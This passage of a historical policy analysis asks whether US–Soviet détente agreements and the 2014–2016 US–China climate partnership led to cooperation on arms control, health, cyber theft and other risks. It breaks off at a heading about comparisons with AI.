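Officials had finished the civil agreements before Nixon arrived. Brezhnev had suggested in January that the two sides negotiate several minor accords in advance and sign them at the summit, according to the Reagan Library's *Study on US Soviet Summits, 1972-79* (1985), by State Department historians. At their first formal session, the leaders arranged to sign one agreement a day to get the most publicity. Kissinger told Nixon that he would probably not want to spend much time on most of them, and in his memoirs he called them "not politically significant". Kissinger's aide Helmut Sonnenfeldt wanted quick decisions on the science and environment agreements so that they would be ready in time, and added that "we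 can always drag our feet later, if necessary" (*Memorandum From Helmut Sonnenfeldt of the National Security Council Staff*, 1972).

But scientists and health officials also wanted the joint work for its own sake, and the summit gave it a higher status. GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, found in *A Progress Report on United States-Soviet Union Cooperative Programs* (1975) that officials in several US departments had already begun to explore joint research with the Soviet Union in 1970 and 1971. The health agreement grew out of conversations at a World Health Organization meeting, according to the Becker Medical Library's *Comrades in Science*.

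There is little sign that the health and environment agreements helped SALT. The arms negotiations had begun in 1969, and their main breakthrough came in May 1971, a year before the civil agreements. The disputes left for the Moscow summit concerned the size of missile silos and which old Soviet submarines should count towards a ceiling. Kissinger and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, worked on them in sessions that ran into the early morning, while other agencies handled health and the environment. Nixon even kept his own SALT delegation in Helsinki, because he didn't want its leader, Gerard Smith, to get much of the credit. So ideas and personal trust had few ways to pass from the scientists to the missile negotiators.

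Before the summit, Nixon expected political progress to help civil cooperation more than the reverse. He told Congress in February 1972 that progress on the major international issues would make bilateral cooperation easier, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. Afterwards he said that the civil agreements would create "a steadily growing vested interest in the maintenance of good relations". Kissinger similarly told the Senate in September 1974 that "progress in one area adds momentum to progress in other areas" and that joint medical and environmental research gave both sides reasons for restraint (Ford Library, 1974). His statement is hard to reconcile with the verdict in his memoirs.

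If the civil agreements did create momentum, it should have shown at the later summits.

| Summit | New civil agreements | Arms control |
|---|---|---|
| Moscow, May 1972 | Environment, health, science and technology, space | Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and SALT I |
| Washington, June 1973 | Agriculture, transport, oceans, atomic energy | Agreement on preventing nuclear war; SALT deadlocked |
| Moscow, June–July 1974 | Energy, housing, artificial heart research | Treaty limiting underground nuclear tests; no SALT agreement |
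| Vladivostok, November 1974 | None | Outline of SALT II |
| Helsinki, July–August 1975 | None | No progress on SALT |
| Vienna, June 1979 | None | SALT II Treaty |

One official aim of the 1973 summit was to strengthen the previous year's cooperative bonds and give the arms talks new impetus, according to remarks in the archive of CVCE (2003), a research centre on European history. The leaders signed four more civil agreements, but the SALT talks remained deadlocked over missiles with several warheads. The next breakthrough came at Vladivostok, where the leaders signed no civil agreements. Six meetings can't prove much, and goodwill might take years to build, but the pattern doesn't support the idea that civil agreements gave the arms talks momentum.

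The summits explain the agreements better than any effect the agreements had on one another. Kissinger recalled using the coming Moscow summit to push both bureaucracies to finish technical agreements. The naval talks followed the same calendar. Moscow accepted the American proposal for talks in late 1970, but the first round took place in October 1971, in the week when the governments announced Nixon's visit, and the second ended days before he left, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. Both leaders wanted a successful meeting, Nixon because he faced an election and Brezhnev because he worried about America's opening to China, and those motives produced both the arms agreements and the civil ones.

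### What did Kissinger get from linkage?

Nixon and Kissinger used issue linkage from the start. In February 1969, Nixon told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that a summit would depend on progress on Vietnam, the Middle East and arms talks. Kissinger put trade last because he regarded most economic deals as favours to Moscow. Health and the environment hardly featured in the bargaining.

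Kissinger's clearest success with linkage involved Berlin and missiles. In January 1971, he proposed tying talks on Western access to West Berlin to progress in SALT, and tying SALT to a freeze on the Soviet build-up of offensive missiles. Moscow had wanted to deal with missile defences first, but by May it had agreed to conclude limits on offensive and defensive missiles together. The four powers occupying Berlin reached an agreement that September. But Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator at SALT, believed that linkage had little to do with the missile concession. His Soviet counterpart had signalled in December 1970 that Moscow would negotiate both sets of limits in parallel, so Kissinger may have spent four months bargaining for something Moscow was already offering.

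Linkage achieved least on Vietnam, Nixon's main concern. When Kissinger went secretly to Moscow in April 1972, Nixon told him not to discuss other business if the Vietnam talks went badly. They did, but Kissinger discussed SALT anyway. On 8 May, Nixon announced that the United States was mining Haiphong harbour in North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. He and Kissinger had feared that Moscow would cancel the planned summit in response, but it went ahead. At Brezhnev's country house, the Soviet leaders berated Nixon at length about the war before the group had dinner. SALT I survived because both governments were willing to set Vietnam aside rather than make arms control depend on it.

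Kissinger's memoirs probably overstate how systematically the United States linked separate negotiations. He wrote that it had tied a planned European security conference to talks on troop reductions, and both to ending the Vietnam War. State Department historians found documents confirming the tie to troop reductions but none confirming the tie to Vietnam.

The US Congress then also linked trade to emigration. In October 1972, the two governments signed a trade agreement that would have lowered tariffs on Soviet goods to the rates that applied to goods from most other countries. Moscow had just imposed an exit tax on Jewish emigrants, and Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik proposed withholding the lower tariffs unless the Soviet Union allowed freer emigration. At first the threat seemed to work. Moscow suspended the tax, and Brezhnev told Kissinger in 1973 that he would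 try to keep Jewish emigration at about 40,000 a year. Jackson pressed on, and Congress passed the Jackson–Vanik amendment in December 1974. The Soviet government rejected the trade agreement weeks later.

Kissinger had warned the Senate that imposing new conditions after a deal would make Moscow doubt that the United States was a reliable partner. He later complained that Congress had "deprived us of economic levers and sharply reduced Soviet emigration", the Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported. He was probably right about the levers, but the emigration figures are less clear. Jewish emigration fell from about 35,000 in 1973 to about 13,000 in 1975, but much of the fall came before the amendment passed, and emigration reached a record of about 51,000 in 1979 with the amendment still in force. Emigration seems to have followed US-Soviet relations, including Moscow's hopes for SALT II, at least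 as closely as it followed the law.

### What did the committees do?

The environmental committee first met in September 1972 and approved 30 topics in 11 areas, from air pollution to earthquake prediction. By November 1973, it had 17 working groups, which had held at least 24 meetings and identified 109 topics of common interest. GAO thought this was too many. Most groups were still exchanging papers and planning projects, but the air pollution and earthquake groups had taken instruments to the Soviet Union for side-by-side comparisons by June 1974. The wildlife and permafrost groups couldn't agree on which of them should study polar bears.

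GAO's auditors found that the exchanges had so far brought the United States little technical benefit. Seven of the American chairmen they interviewed thought the flow of information had favoured the Soviet Union, and four thought both sides had gained. But officials hadn't expected large scientific returns for at least five years, and some cared more about building a working relationship. The auditors were writing less than three years after the summit, which was too early to judge most of the research.

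Except for the space project, the agreements had no dedicated funding. Project managers had to find money in their agencies' ordinary budgets, and many struggled. One group received Soviet data on marine pollution but never had it translated, because translation cost about $10 a page. Some domestic research may have lost a little money to the exchanges as a result. The arms talks used different staff and had the president's attention, and there is no sign that they lost money.

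The health programme similarly involved visits, workshops and joint studies. Two cancer specialists from Moscow spent two months touring American hospitals and medical schools in late 1972, and five Soviet scientists visited St Louis two years later for a project on heart disease. The National Academies' *Scientists, Engineers, and Track-Two Diplomacy* (2004), a favourable account of the whole effort, reports that the atomic energy agreement of 1973 led to hundreds of exchanges. It argues that the 11 science agreements of 1972–1974 achieved their political purpose for a few years by turning the idea of détente into highly visible activity.

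Other assessments are less favorable. Reviewing Catherine Ailes and Arthur Pardee's book-length study of the science and technology agreement in *Science, Technology and Superpowers*, William Carey was left asking whether the glass was half full or half empty. A scientist cited in a Congressional Research Service report (1977) thought that the oceans agreement helped Soviet colleagues by making their preferred projects official, but noted that the Soviet Union had joined the Deep Sea Drilling Project before the agreement took effect, so it was hard to see what difference the agreement had made there. Other agreements raise the same problem, because governments like to relabel work that is already under way.

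### Smallpox and the secret weapons programme

Smallpox eradication is the most famous example of Soviet–American cooperation on a global risk, but détente can't have caused it. The Soviet deputy health minister, Viktor Zhdanov, proposed a worldwide campaign at the World Health Assembly in 1958, and the Soviet Union later donated well over a billion doses of vaccine. The United States began supporting vaccination across West and Central Africa in the mid-1960s. In 1967, the World Health Organization started a much larger campaign under an American epidemiologist, Donald Henderson. Smallpox was already gone from most of the world when Nixon reached Moscow. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the organisation declared the disease eradicated in May 1980, five months after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan.

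Cooperation against polio also began in a tense period. Albert Sabin, an American virologist, met his Soviet counterpart, Mikhail Chumakov, in 1956 during visits that both governments had approved, according to Newsday. Soviet doctors then tested Sabin's oral vaccine on millions of people. The two countries' general exchange agreement of 1958 included health. Détente expanded health cooperation and made it more formal, but the two governments had already cooperated a good deal on health through the Berlin and Cuban crises.

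There is also little sign that success against smallpox made the superpowers more cooperative about weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing or stockpiling biological weapons, opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in 1975. The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that kept the treaty's official documents. Yet at about the time of the first health exchanges, it set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that secretly developed biological weapons. The wider Soviet programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. According to Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, the programme made a weapon from a strain of smallpox that came from India, where Soviet doctors had gone to help fight the disease.

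Years of contact between American and Soviet doctors didn't reveal or restrain the Soviet biological weapons programme. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and Soviet health officials were still giving American scientists that explanation in 1988. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted the military's responsibility in 1992. US intelligence agencies screened the health exchanges, but they were looking for military technology that Soviet visitors might take home, according to the Reagan Library's *Treaties & Agreements*, a file of official papers from the early 1980s.

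The cooperation was still worthwhile, since smallpox had killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century. But this case seriously weakens the idea that good conduct on one risk is evidence of good conduct on another. The Soviet health ministry could be an honest partner against smallpox while other parts of the state were turning the virus into a weapon. Anyone who judged Soviet intentions on biological weapons by the eradication campaign would have been badly wrong.

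### From Helsinki to clean air

The best case for spillover during détente comes from Europe. In August 1975, 35 states signed the Helsinki Final Act, which came out of a security conference that Moscow had wanted for years, chiefly to gain acceptance of Europe's post-war borders. In return, Western governments secured commitments on human rights. The Act also called for cooperation on the environment, including on air pollution that drifts across borders.

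That December, Brezhnev proposed Europe-wide conferences on the environment, transport and energy, partly to keep détente moving. Norway and Sweden saw a chance to act on the sulphur from power stations in Britain and central Europe that was making their lakes acidic. They had found it difficult to get the polluters to act, and now took the issue to the UN Economic Commission for Europe, one of the few bodies to which both East and West belonged. A joint programme began measuring the pollution in the late 1970s, with centres in Oslo and Moscow. In November 1979, more than 30 countries signed the Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution.

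In this case, the timing fits and the agreements were connected. The Final Act named the problem, Brezhnev asked for a follow-up, and diplomats used the opening to negotiate a convention. But détente wasn't the only cause. Sweden had raised acid rain at a UN conference in 1972, and a study by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly Western countries, had already shown that sulphur travelled long distances. The Helsinki process added a Soviet leader who wanted another agreement and cared less about its subject. Western governments could give him one on the environment with little risk to their security.

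The 1979 convention set no limits on emissions, but it proved more than symbolic. Its members kept meeting after the invasion of Afghanistan, which came six weeks after the signing, and 21 of them agreed in 1985 to cut sulphur emissions, or the amount crossing their borders, by 30%. The Soviet Union signed, while the United States and Britain did not. However, security negotiations had influenced environmental cooperation rather than the other way round. The air pollution talks did not lead to a treaty in the parallel negotiations on troop reductions, which ended without one in 1989.

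### What survived Afghanistan?

After Soviet forces invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, US President Jimmy Carter asked the Senate to put off its vote on SALT II, and the Senate never approved the treaty. His government also cut funding for the scientific exchanges. After Poland's communist government declared martial law in 1981, Washington let the space, energy and science agreements expire. It broke off talks on renewing the transport agreement when a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983.

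The Reagan Library file includes a comparison of American participation in the exchanges before and after the invasion:

| Agreement | Participation in 1982 as a share of 1979 |
|---|---:|
| Atomic energy | 75% |
| Health and artificial heart | 54% |
| Transport | 50% |
| Environment | 45% |
| Agriculture | 21% |
| Science and technology | 11% |
| Oceans | 5% |
| Energy | 0% |

Health and environmental cooperation survived at about half its former level. In October 1980, seven American scientists attended a cancer workshop in Moscow, and in August 1983 Moscow's zoos sent three young Siberian tigers to the United States under the environmental agreement. The United States kept these programmes mainly because its own agencies found them useful. Participation figures understate the value of some of the work that continued. Participation under the oceans agreement had almost vanished, yet one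 joint Antarctic cruise in 1982 saved the US oceans agency about $1.25 million.

The programmes were slowly declining. A ban on high-level contacts left the environmental agreement without an American co-chairman, and officials warned that nobody would replace projects as they ended. They described the policy as keeping the structure of five agreements "while watching them atrophy". The vested interest that Nixon had promised was mostly among scientists and technical agencies, who managed to save some of their own projects but had far too little influence to restrain either government in a crisis.

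The arms limits lasted because each side valued the restrictions on the other's weapons, which did not depend on thriving medical exchanges. Washington and Moscow broadly observed SALT II until 1986, although it never came into force, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty remained in effect until 2002.

The naval agreement fared best. Under it, the two sides had to meet every year and send complaints through naval attachés, the officers posted to each embassy, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The historian David Winkler shows in a book reviewed by Air University that serious incidents became much rarer after 1972. He says the agreement lasted because of the annual meetings and because it used attachés instead of diplomats.

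The next meeting after the invasion was due in Moscow in May 1980. That April, the US Navy accused Soviet ships and aircraft of repeatedly breaking the rules around the *Harlan County*, an American ship observing exercises in the Barents Sea. Winkler (2022) recounts in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* that the head of the US Navy considered postponing the meeting. A Pentagon lawyer, M. J. Cifrino, objected that a delay would let Moscow claim that the United States had breached the agreement, and that the annual meeting existed to deal with this kind of complaint. The Americans went to Moscow two weeks later but refused the usual lavish entertainment. This somewhat hurt their hosts, who kept pointing out that the Soviet Navy hadn't invaded Afghanistan.

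Talks continued every year in what Winkler calls a "saltines and seltzer" format. Soviet visitors who had toured New York and Newport in 1979 went to a home and garden shop in Virginia in 1981. The talks remained effective. In 1983, the US Navy secretary, John Lehman, said that patterns of Soviet harassment had stopped after the Americans raised them, and that Navy pilots had changed how they approached Soviet bombers.

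The naval talks lasted because both navies feared that a reckless young officer could start a war, and that fear grew when relations worsened. They also needed very little presidential involvement. Their separation from other business protected them but left them with little influence on anything else. Several other Western navies signed similar agreements with Moscow, but it took 17 years and a new Soviet leader before the superpowers extended the idea to their ground and air forces in 1989. All of these later agreements concerned military safety.

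The case that the détente agreements strengthened one another is strongest over a longer period. The historian Giordana Pulcini asks whether the arms accords of 1972 were a lost opportunity or the beginning of a process that led to greater results. A similar question applies to the exchanges on health and the environment. In early 1984, US officials suggested reviving this work to show that Washington was serious about dialogue, and they could build on the agreements that had survived. Two years later, the Soviet Academy of Sciences let an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, install seismic instruments near the main Soviet nuclear test site, which helped show that outsiders could monitor a ban on testing. American and Soviet seismologists had been comparing instruments since the early 1970s under the environmental agreement. That experience may well have made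 the project easier, but Mikhail Gorbachev had a strong reason to let the Americans in anyway, because he had halted Soviet tests in 1985 and wanted the world to believe him.

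## Did the US–China climate partnership of 2014–2016 lead to cooperation on other risks?

The détente agreements came out of a general improvement in relations, so it is hard to tell whether any of them caused another. The US–China climate partnership is a better test. Barack Obama and Xi Jinping built it between 2013 and 2016, while their governments were quarrelling more about the South China Sea, hacking and trade, so better relations can't easily explain any cooperation that accompanied it.

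### How the two governments came together on climate

The United States and China had opposed each other in climate negotiations since the 1990s. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, only developed countries took on binding emissions targets, and the US Senate would not accept a treaty without similar commitments from China. Todd Stern, who became Obama's climate envoy in 2009, wanted to end that division and hoped this would improve relations more broadly. In Georgetown University's *Todd Stern* (2019), an interview about the negotiations, he recalls telling his Chinese counterpart, Xie Zhenhua, at their first meeting that climate could become a "positive pillar" in a relationship full of disputes.

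Stern and Xie's first big attempt at a deal, at the Copenhagen climate conference in December 2009, went badly. Obama had to walk uninvited into a meeting of the Chinese, Indian, Brazilian and South African leaders before China would accept any international review of developing countries' emissions reports. Stern and Xie kept talking. They met more than a hundred times, by Stern's estimate in NewsChina's *Cooler Relations (II)*. They visited each other's home towns, and Stern took Xie to a baseball game in Chicago.

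In April 2013, the two governments set up a Climate Change Working Group, which the new US secretary of state, John Kerry, had pushed for. It ran projects on vehicles, electricity grids, carbon capture, energy efficiency and emissions data, and had to report to both countries' leaders every year, according to Yu's *Positive Breakthroughs*. That June, Obama and Xi met at the Sunnylands estate in California and agreed to work towards phasing down hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners that trap far more heat than the same weight of carbon dioxide. They planned to control HFCs through the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. HFCs were a good place to start because the subject was narrow and a working treaty already existed.

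In January 2014, Kerry asked Stern what they should do next. A member of Stern's team suggested that the two presidents announce their targets for the 2015 Paris climate conference together. Stern liked the idea but doubted that China, which presented itself as a champion of developing countries, would want to make a joint announcement with the United States. He raised it with Xie in February, and the two sides negotiated in secret for nine months.

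In *How a deal was sealed*, the journalist Jeff Goodell reconstructs those months from interviews with Stern and John Podesta, Obama's climate adviser. Obama wrote to Xi in March about climate, North Korea and the South China Sea. In June, his government proposed rules to cut carbon emissions from US power plants by 30% by 2030, which let his negotiators promise cuts that didn't depend on Congress. Chinese officials said in July that a deal would have to wait until 2015. Obama wrote again in September, and later that month the Chinese vice-premier, Zhang Gaoli, told him in New York that Xi had decided to go ahead.

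China gave its first figures in the last week of October, when it offered to stop its emissions rising by 2030. The Americans couldn't get an earlier date because the Communist Party's Standing Committee had already approved that one. The Americans feared that critics at home would call the deal one-sided, so they also pressed China to publish an internal goal for clean energy. China agreed, and in return kept a distinction between the duties of rich and poor countries. The negotiators settled the last details the day before the summit.

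The United States and China issued the *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change* in Beijing on 12 November 2014. The United States intended to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 26–28% below their 2005 level by 2025. China intended its carbon dioxide emissions to peak around 2030 and the share of its energy from non-fossil sources to reach about 20% by 2030. Neither country's targets were legally binding.

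Three more joint statements followed. In September 2015, China promised a national market in emissions permits and more money for climate work in poorer countries. In March 2016, both governments said they would sign the Paris Agreement on the day it opened for signature. In September 2016, just before a G20 summit in Hangzhou, they announced that they were formally joining the agreement.

### Cooperation spread within climate policy

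Stern calls the 2014 announcement the most important event on the way to the Paris Agreement. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but others thought the same at the time. Jairam Ramesh, a former Indian environment minister who had often opposed the US position, told Goodell that Obama and Xi had broken "the logjam of climate politics". When the Paris conference opened, more than 180 countries had put forward targets of their own.

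The text of the Paris Agreement also contains evidence of the partnership's influence. Rich and poor countries had argued for two decades over the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which rich countries should do more. For the 2014 announcement, American and Chinese negotiators added the words "in light of different national circumstances", which allowed a country's duties to change as it grew richer. The Paris Agreement uses the same words. The two countries then helped bring the agreement into force within a year. It needed at least 55 countries to join that together produced at least 55% of global emissions, and the United States and China accounted for about 38%.

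The deal on HFCs, which are used as refrigerants, followed a similar path. Obama and Xi repeated their Sunnylands commitment at a G20 meeting in September 2013 and again in the 2014 announcement. In October 2016, nearly 200 countries met in Kigali, Rwanda, and amended the Montreal Protocol to phase down HFCs. The US and China had pursued this proposal under the same treaty for three years, so there is little doubt that their commitment was connected to the amendment, although many other countries had campaigned for it too.

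It is harder to say how much the partnership changed China's own plans. In *China-U.S. Strategic Collaboration* (2021), a collection from the government-affiliated Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, Li Yanliang gives several domestic reasons for China's shift: public anger over smog, slowing growth, and excess capacity in the coal and steel industries. China might well have announced a peak in emissions without Obama. But Li also writes that promises at summits sometimes went beyond the compromises diplomats had prepared, which suggests the partnership got at least a little more out of both governments.

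### Did it spread to other risks?

Cooperation on climate may have spilled over into four other agreements or joint efforts from the same years, on hacking, Ebola, the security of nuclear material and Iran's nuclear programme. The period was crowded, with these efforts, the climate talks and the main US–China disputes all happening within a few years.

| Date | Climate | Other risks | Disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
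| June 2013 | Deal on refrigerant gases | Presidents agree to negotiate on cyber security | US complaints about commercial hacking |
| November 2013 | Working group active | Interim nuclear deal with Iran | China declares an air defence zone over the East China Sea |
| May 2014 | Secret talks on targets | Cyber talks freeze | US charges five Chinese officers with hacking |
| September 2014 | Xi decides to make a joint announcement | US and China begin working together on Ebola | China building islands in the South China Sea |
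| July 2015 | Preparations for Paris | Final nuclear deal with Iran | Anger over the theft of US personnel records |
| September 2015 | Second joint statement | Agreement on commercial cyber theft | US prepares sanctions |
| March 2016 | Third joint statement | Joint statement on nuclear security | Chinese missiles on a disputed island |

Of the agreements that might have grown out of the climate partnership, the one on cyber theft has the most suggestive timing. Obama announced it beside Xi on 25 September 2015, the day of their second climate statement. Each government promised not to "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" for commercial advantage, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

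But the two agreements had very different origins. In May 2014, US prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with stealing secrets from American companies. In The Federalist Society's *Book Review* (2019), a talk about his memoir, John Carlin, who ran the Justice Department's national security division when the charges were filed, compares the case to a giant "No Trespass" sign. China denied the accusations, and talks on cyber security stopped. A year later, US officials accused Chinese hackers of taking the personal records of more than 22 million current and former federal employees. In the weeks before Xi's state visit, reports appeared that the White House was preparing sanctions.

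Xi sent his security chief, Meng Jianzhu, to Washington at once. Jeh Johnson, the secretary of homeland security, hosted four days of meetings, according to the White House's *Readout of Senior Administration Officials' Meeting* (2015). On the last night, the Secret Service wouldn't let a group of junior Chinese officials through the White House gate. They moved to a hotel near the zoo, where about two dozen American and Chinese officials and interpreters exchanged drafts until three in the morning.

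Two Americans who took part told the Los Angeles Times (2017) that China gave way because it feared sanctions would spoil Xi's visit. Wiseman and Dilanian (2015) reported in *US-China agreement on hackers marks progress on cybertheft issue* that Dmitri Alperovitch, co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, gave the same explanation the day after the announcement. Other experts thought Xi also wanted to rein in military officers who were hacking for private profit. Nobody on either side seems to have credited the climate talks, which had different negotiators. The climate work may have made the state visit more valuable to Xi, and so the threat of spoiling it more effective, but that would be a small contribution.

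The events of 2014 are more direct evidence against spillover. The US government had charged Chinese officers while seeking Xi's agreement on emissions. China stopped talking about hacking but continued the secret climate negotiation. Both governments kept the two subjects apart, which probably saved the climate deal.

Like the climate deal, the cyber agreement led other countries to make commitments on the same subject. China soon made a similar pact with Britain, and in November 2015 G20 leaders adopted the same rule against commercial cyber theft, which the Carnegie Endowment (2021) calls a landmark in cyber diplomacy. Alperovitch said in 2017 that Chinese hacking of American companies had fallen by more than 90%.

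The Ebola epidemic in West Africa began in early 2014, and by August it was spreading faster than aid workers could contain it. Gayle Smith ran the response at Obama's National Security Council. *How Foes Can Defeat a Common Enemy* gives her account of the approach to China. In September, Susan Rice, the national security adviser, asked for more Chinese help while in Beijing to prepare for the presidents' November summit. Smith and Ryan Hass, the council's China director, then visited China's ambassador, Cui Tiankai. For most of the meeting, the two sides recited what they were already doing. Smith then showed Cui a projection of the epidemic in which cases rose almost vertically, and told him that only two countries were big enough to bend the curve.

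China sent mobile laboratories, and in November Cui proudly showed Smith a photograph of American soldiers unloading them from Chinese planes. American and Chinese staff worked side by side in a laboratory in Sierra Leone. China gave far less than the United States, but more than it had in earlier emergencies abroad.

Smith writes that the decision to approach China "did not emanate from China policy" and followed from Obama's order to get help from every country that could offer it. She thinks China took part because it remembered the SARS epidemic of 2003, had workers and investments in the region and wanted recognition as a responsible power. She doesn't mention the climate talks in her explanation. The timing also fits poorly with spillover, since the Ebola work began two months before the climate announcement, when few people knew that a deal was coming. The two countries could also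 draw on earlier health cooperation. CSIS's *Advancing U.S.-China Coordination amid Strategic Competition* describes how American and Chinese doctors worked together on HIV in the early 2000s.

US and Chinese support for a new African disease control centre grew out of the Ebola epidemic. In April 2015, US Secretary of State John Kerry signed an agreement with the African Union to help create the centre, and the American official Thomas Frieden said the epidemic had confirmed the need for it (ADF, 2015). China supported the centre through a separate agreement. This looks like a case of cooperation leading to more cooperation, but only within health.

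The United States and China were already cooperating on nuclear security, which means keeping nuclear material away from thieves and terrorists, before their climate partnership began. In January 2011 they agreed to build a nuclear security training centre in Beijing, which opened in March 2016. Two weeks later, Obama and Xi issued statements on climate and on nuclear security on the same day in Washington. Xi was there for a nuclear security summit, so if work on either subject helped the other at that meeting, nuclear security probably helped climate.

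Negotiations over Iran's nuclear programme were older still, and China had been part of the six-power group conducting them since 2006. Some people worked on both climate and Iran. Ernest Moniz, the US energy secretary, spent a day in Beijing in July 2014 discussing the cost of emissions cuts, and the next year he negotiated the technical side of the Iran deal, though mostly with Iran's atomic energy chief. China's main contribution was to help redesign an Iranian reactor so that it would produce much less plutonium.

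Like China, Russia helped conclude the Iran deal, although it had no climate partnership with Washington and was under US sanctions over Ukraine. Climate diplomacy is therefore not needed to explain China's cooperation on Iran.

### Did it steady the relationship?

Some participants claim more modestly that the partnership stopped relations from getting worse. Paul Bodnar, who worked on energy and climate at Obama's National Security Council, told Time that agreeing on climate "helped steady the relationship" while the two governments were at odds over the economy and security. Li similarly writes that leaders in both capitals were looking for a subject on which practical cooperation could stabilise relations. The presidents called climate "a new pillar in their bilateral relationship" in the *U.S.-China Joint Presidential Statement on Climate Change* (2015).

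The claim is plausible, since climate gave Obama and Xi a reason to meet and something to announce. But it is hard to check because Bodnar names no dispute that ended sooner, or crisis that passed more easily, as a result of climate cooperation.

The dispute over the South China Sea continued throughout the climate partnership. China was building artificial islands on reefs there during the secret climate talks. In September 2015, at the press conference where Obama announced the cyber agreement, Xi said that China had no intention of militarising the Spratly Islands. The next month, a US destroyer sailed close to one of the new islands to challenge China's claims. In July 2016, an international tribunal rejected most of the legal basis for those claims, and China refused to accept the ruling. By that September, when the two countries formally joined the Paris Agreement, China was building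 military facilities on the islands. The Los Angeles Times' *Obama makes progress on climate change* (2016) called climate the bright spot in Obama's China policy.

At the November 2014 summit, the two governments also made some progress on military safety, agreeing to notify each other of major military activities and to follow rules for encounters at sea and in the air. These measures come closer to reducing a catastrophic risk than anything else in the period. But defence officials negotiated them, and Xi had proposed the idea at Sunnylands in 2013, before the climate negotiation began. The summit gave both climate and defence officials a deadline, much as the Moscow summit had in 1972.

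The partnership might also have done harm. According to CSIS, some American analysts worry that seeking China's help on shared problems gives it leverage to ask the United States to back off elsewhere. The charges against Chinese officers and the threat of sanctions suggest that Obama conceded little on hacking for the sake of climate. It is harder to know whether the partnership made him more cautious in the South China Sea.

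### What lasted after 2016

Donald Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. His government also ended the Climate Change Working Group and a ten-year programme of energy cooperation begun in 2008, according to Columbia's Center on Global Energy Policy. US–China relations were worsening by then, but the climate partnership broke down mainly because of American domestic politics. Trump had campaigned against the agreement and would probably have left it however well he got on with Xi.

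On the whole, the other joint efforts fared no better. In December 2018, the US Justice Department charged two more Chinese hackers and accused China of breaking its 2015 promise. Smith writes that health cooperation was already declining when Ebola broke out in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018. The Quincy Institute's *Green cooperation, green competition* (2020) noted that it collapsed during the COVID-19 pandemic. By then the two governments also disagreed over the African disease control centre they had both supported, because US officials objected to China's plan to build the centre's headquarters. Some technical work on nuclear security continued. American and Chinese engineers helped convert research reactors in Ghana and Nigeria to run without highly enriched uranium, finishing in 2017 and 2018. China had built both reactors, and each government had its own reasons for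 wanting the uranium out of use.

Multilateral climate agreements survived much better than the bilateral partnership. China stayed in the Paris Agreement and in 2020 promised to become carbon neutral before 2060. It accepted the Kigali amendment in 2021. The US Senate approved the amendment in September 2022, when relations between the two countries were at one of their lowest points in decades. It did so partly because American chemical companies wanted to sell the replacement gases. Local ties also lasted, and California was still signing climate agreements with China in 2023.

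When Joe Biden took office in 2021, he appointed Kerry as his climate envoy, and China brought Xie back. According to ChinaFile, Kerry wanted to "silo" climate, or shield it from the two countries' other disputes. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, rejected this in September 2021, telling Kerry that if climate cooperation was an oasis in a desert, the desert would sooner or later swallow it. Stern had similarly warned in Brookings' *Can the United States and China reboot their climate cooperation?* (2020) that cooperation wouldn't restart unless the two governments learnt to manage the wider relationship.

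Wang's remark was partly a bargaining position. He wanted concessions on other subjects in exchange for help on climate, a tactic known as issue linkage. Two months later, at the Glasgow conference, China signed a joint climate declaration with the United States despite having won few concessions. Tu (2022) still thought the attempt to isolate climate from other subjects had only a slim chance of success, and it soon failed.

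In August 2022, Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. China responded by cancelling three sets of military talks and suspending cooperation on climate, narcotics, cross-border crime, legal assistance and illegal migration. The two countries' earlier cooperation on climate did not prevent any of these steps. One of the cancelled meetings was the regular consultation on safety at sea, whereas the equivalent US–Soviet naval talks had continued in 1980 despite the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

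Xie and Kerry still spoke informally at that November's UN climate conference, and formal talks resumed after Biden and Xi met in Bali the same month. In July 2023, Kerry spent four days with Xie in Beijing. They met again at Sunnylands in early November, and the two governments published the Sunnylands statement on 14 November, the day before Biden and Xi held a summit near San Francisco. In it, the United States and China (2023) reaffirmed their two climate declarations of 2021, restarted the working group, agreed that their 2035 targets would cover all greenhouse gases and promised to work together on methane. Stern considered methane the most important part, but told NewsChina a year later that China had not moved far enough on it.

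CSIS's *What the Sunnylands Statement Means for U.S.-China Climate Cooperation* reports that the Sunnylands statement had taken two years to negotiate and that wider disputes had stalled the Glasgow declaration. This is what one would expect if relations between the two countries controlled climate talks rather than the reverse. The November summit also restored military contacts and produced the agreement to start talks on AI. The thaw in relations can explain all three developments without any one of them causing another.

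Personal trust mattered. Kerry and Xie had worked together during the Obama administration, and they reached their first joint statement within three months of Biden's inauguration. Both had left their posts by the spring of 2024. Clean energy had also become a source of conflict by that September, when the United States raised tariffs on Chinese electric vehicles to 100% and on solar cells to 50%.

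Trump began a second withdrawal from the Paris Agreement on his first day back in office in January 2025, and official climate cooperation has largely disappeared since. Relations improved in 2026, which has helped cooperation on trade, narcotics and AI but has not revived it on climate. In 2014, by contrast, climate cooperation flourished while relations worsened. Good relations were therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for climate cooperation, which depended most on a US president who wanted it and a Chinese government that saw some advantage in it.

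### How far the comparison with AI goes

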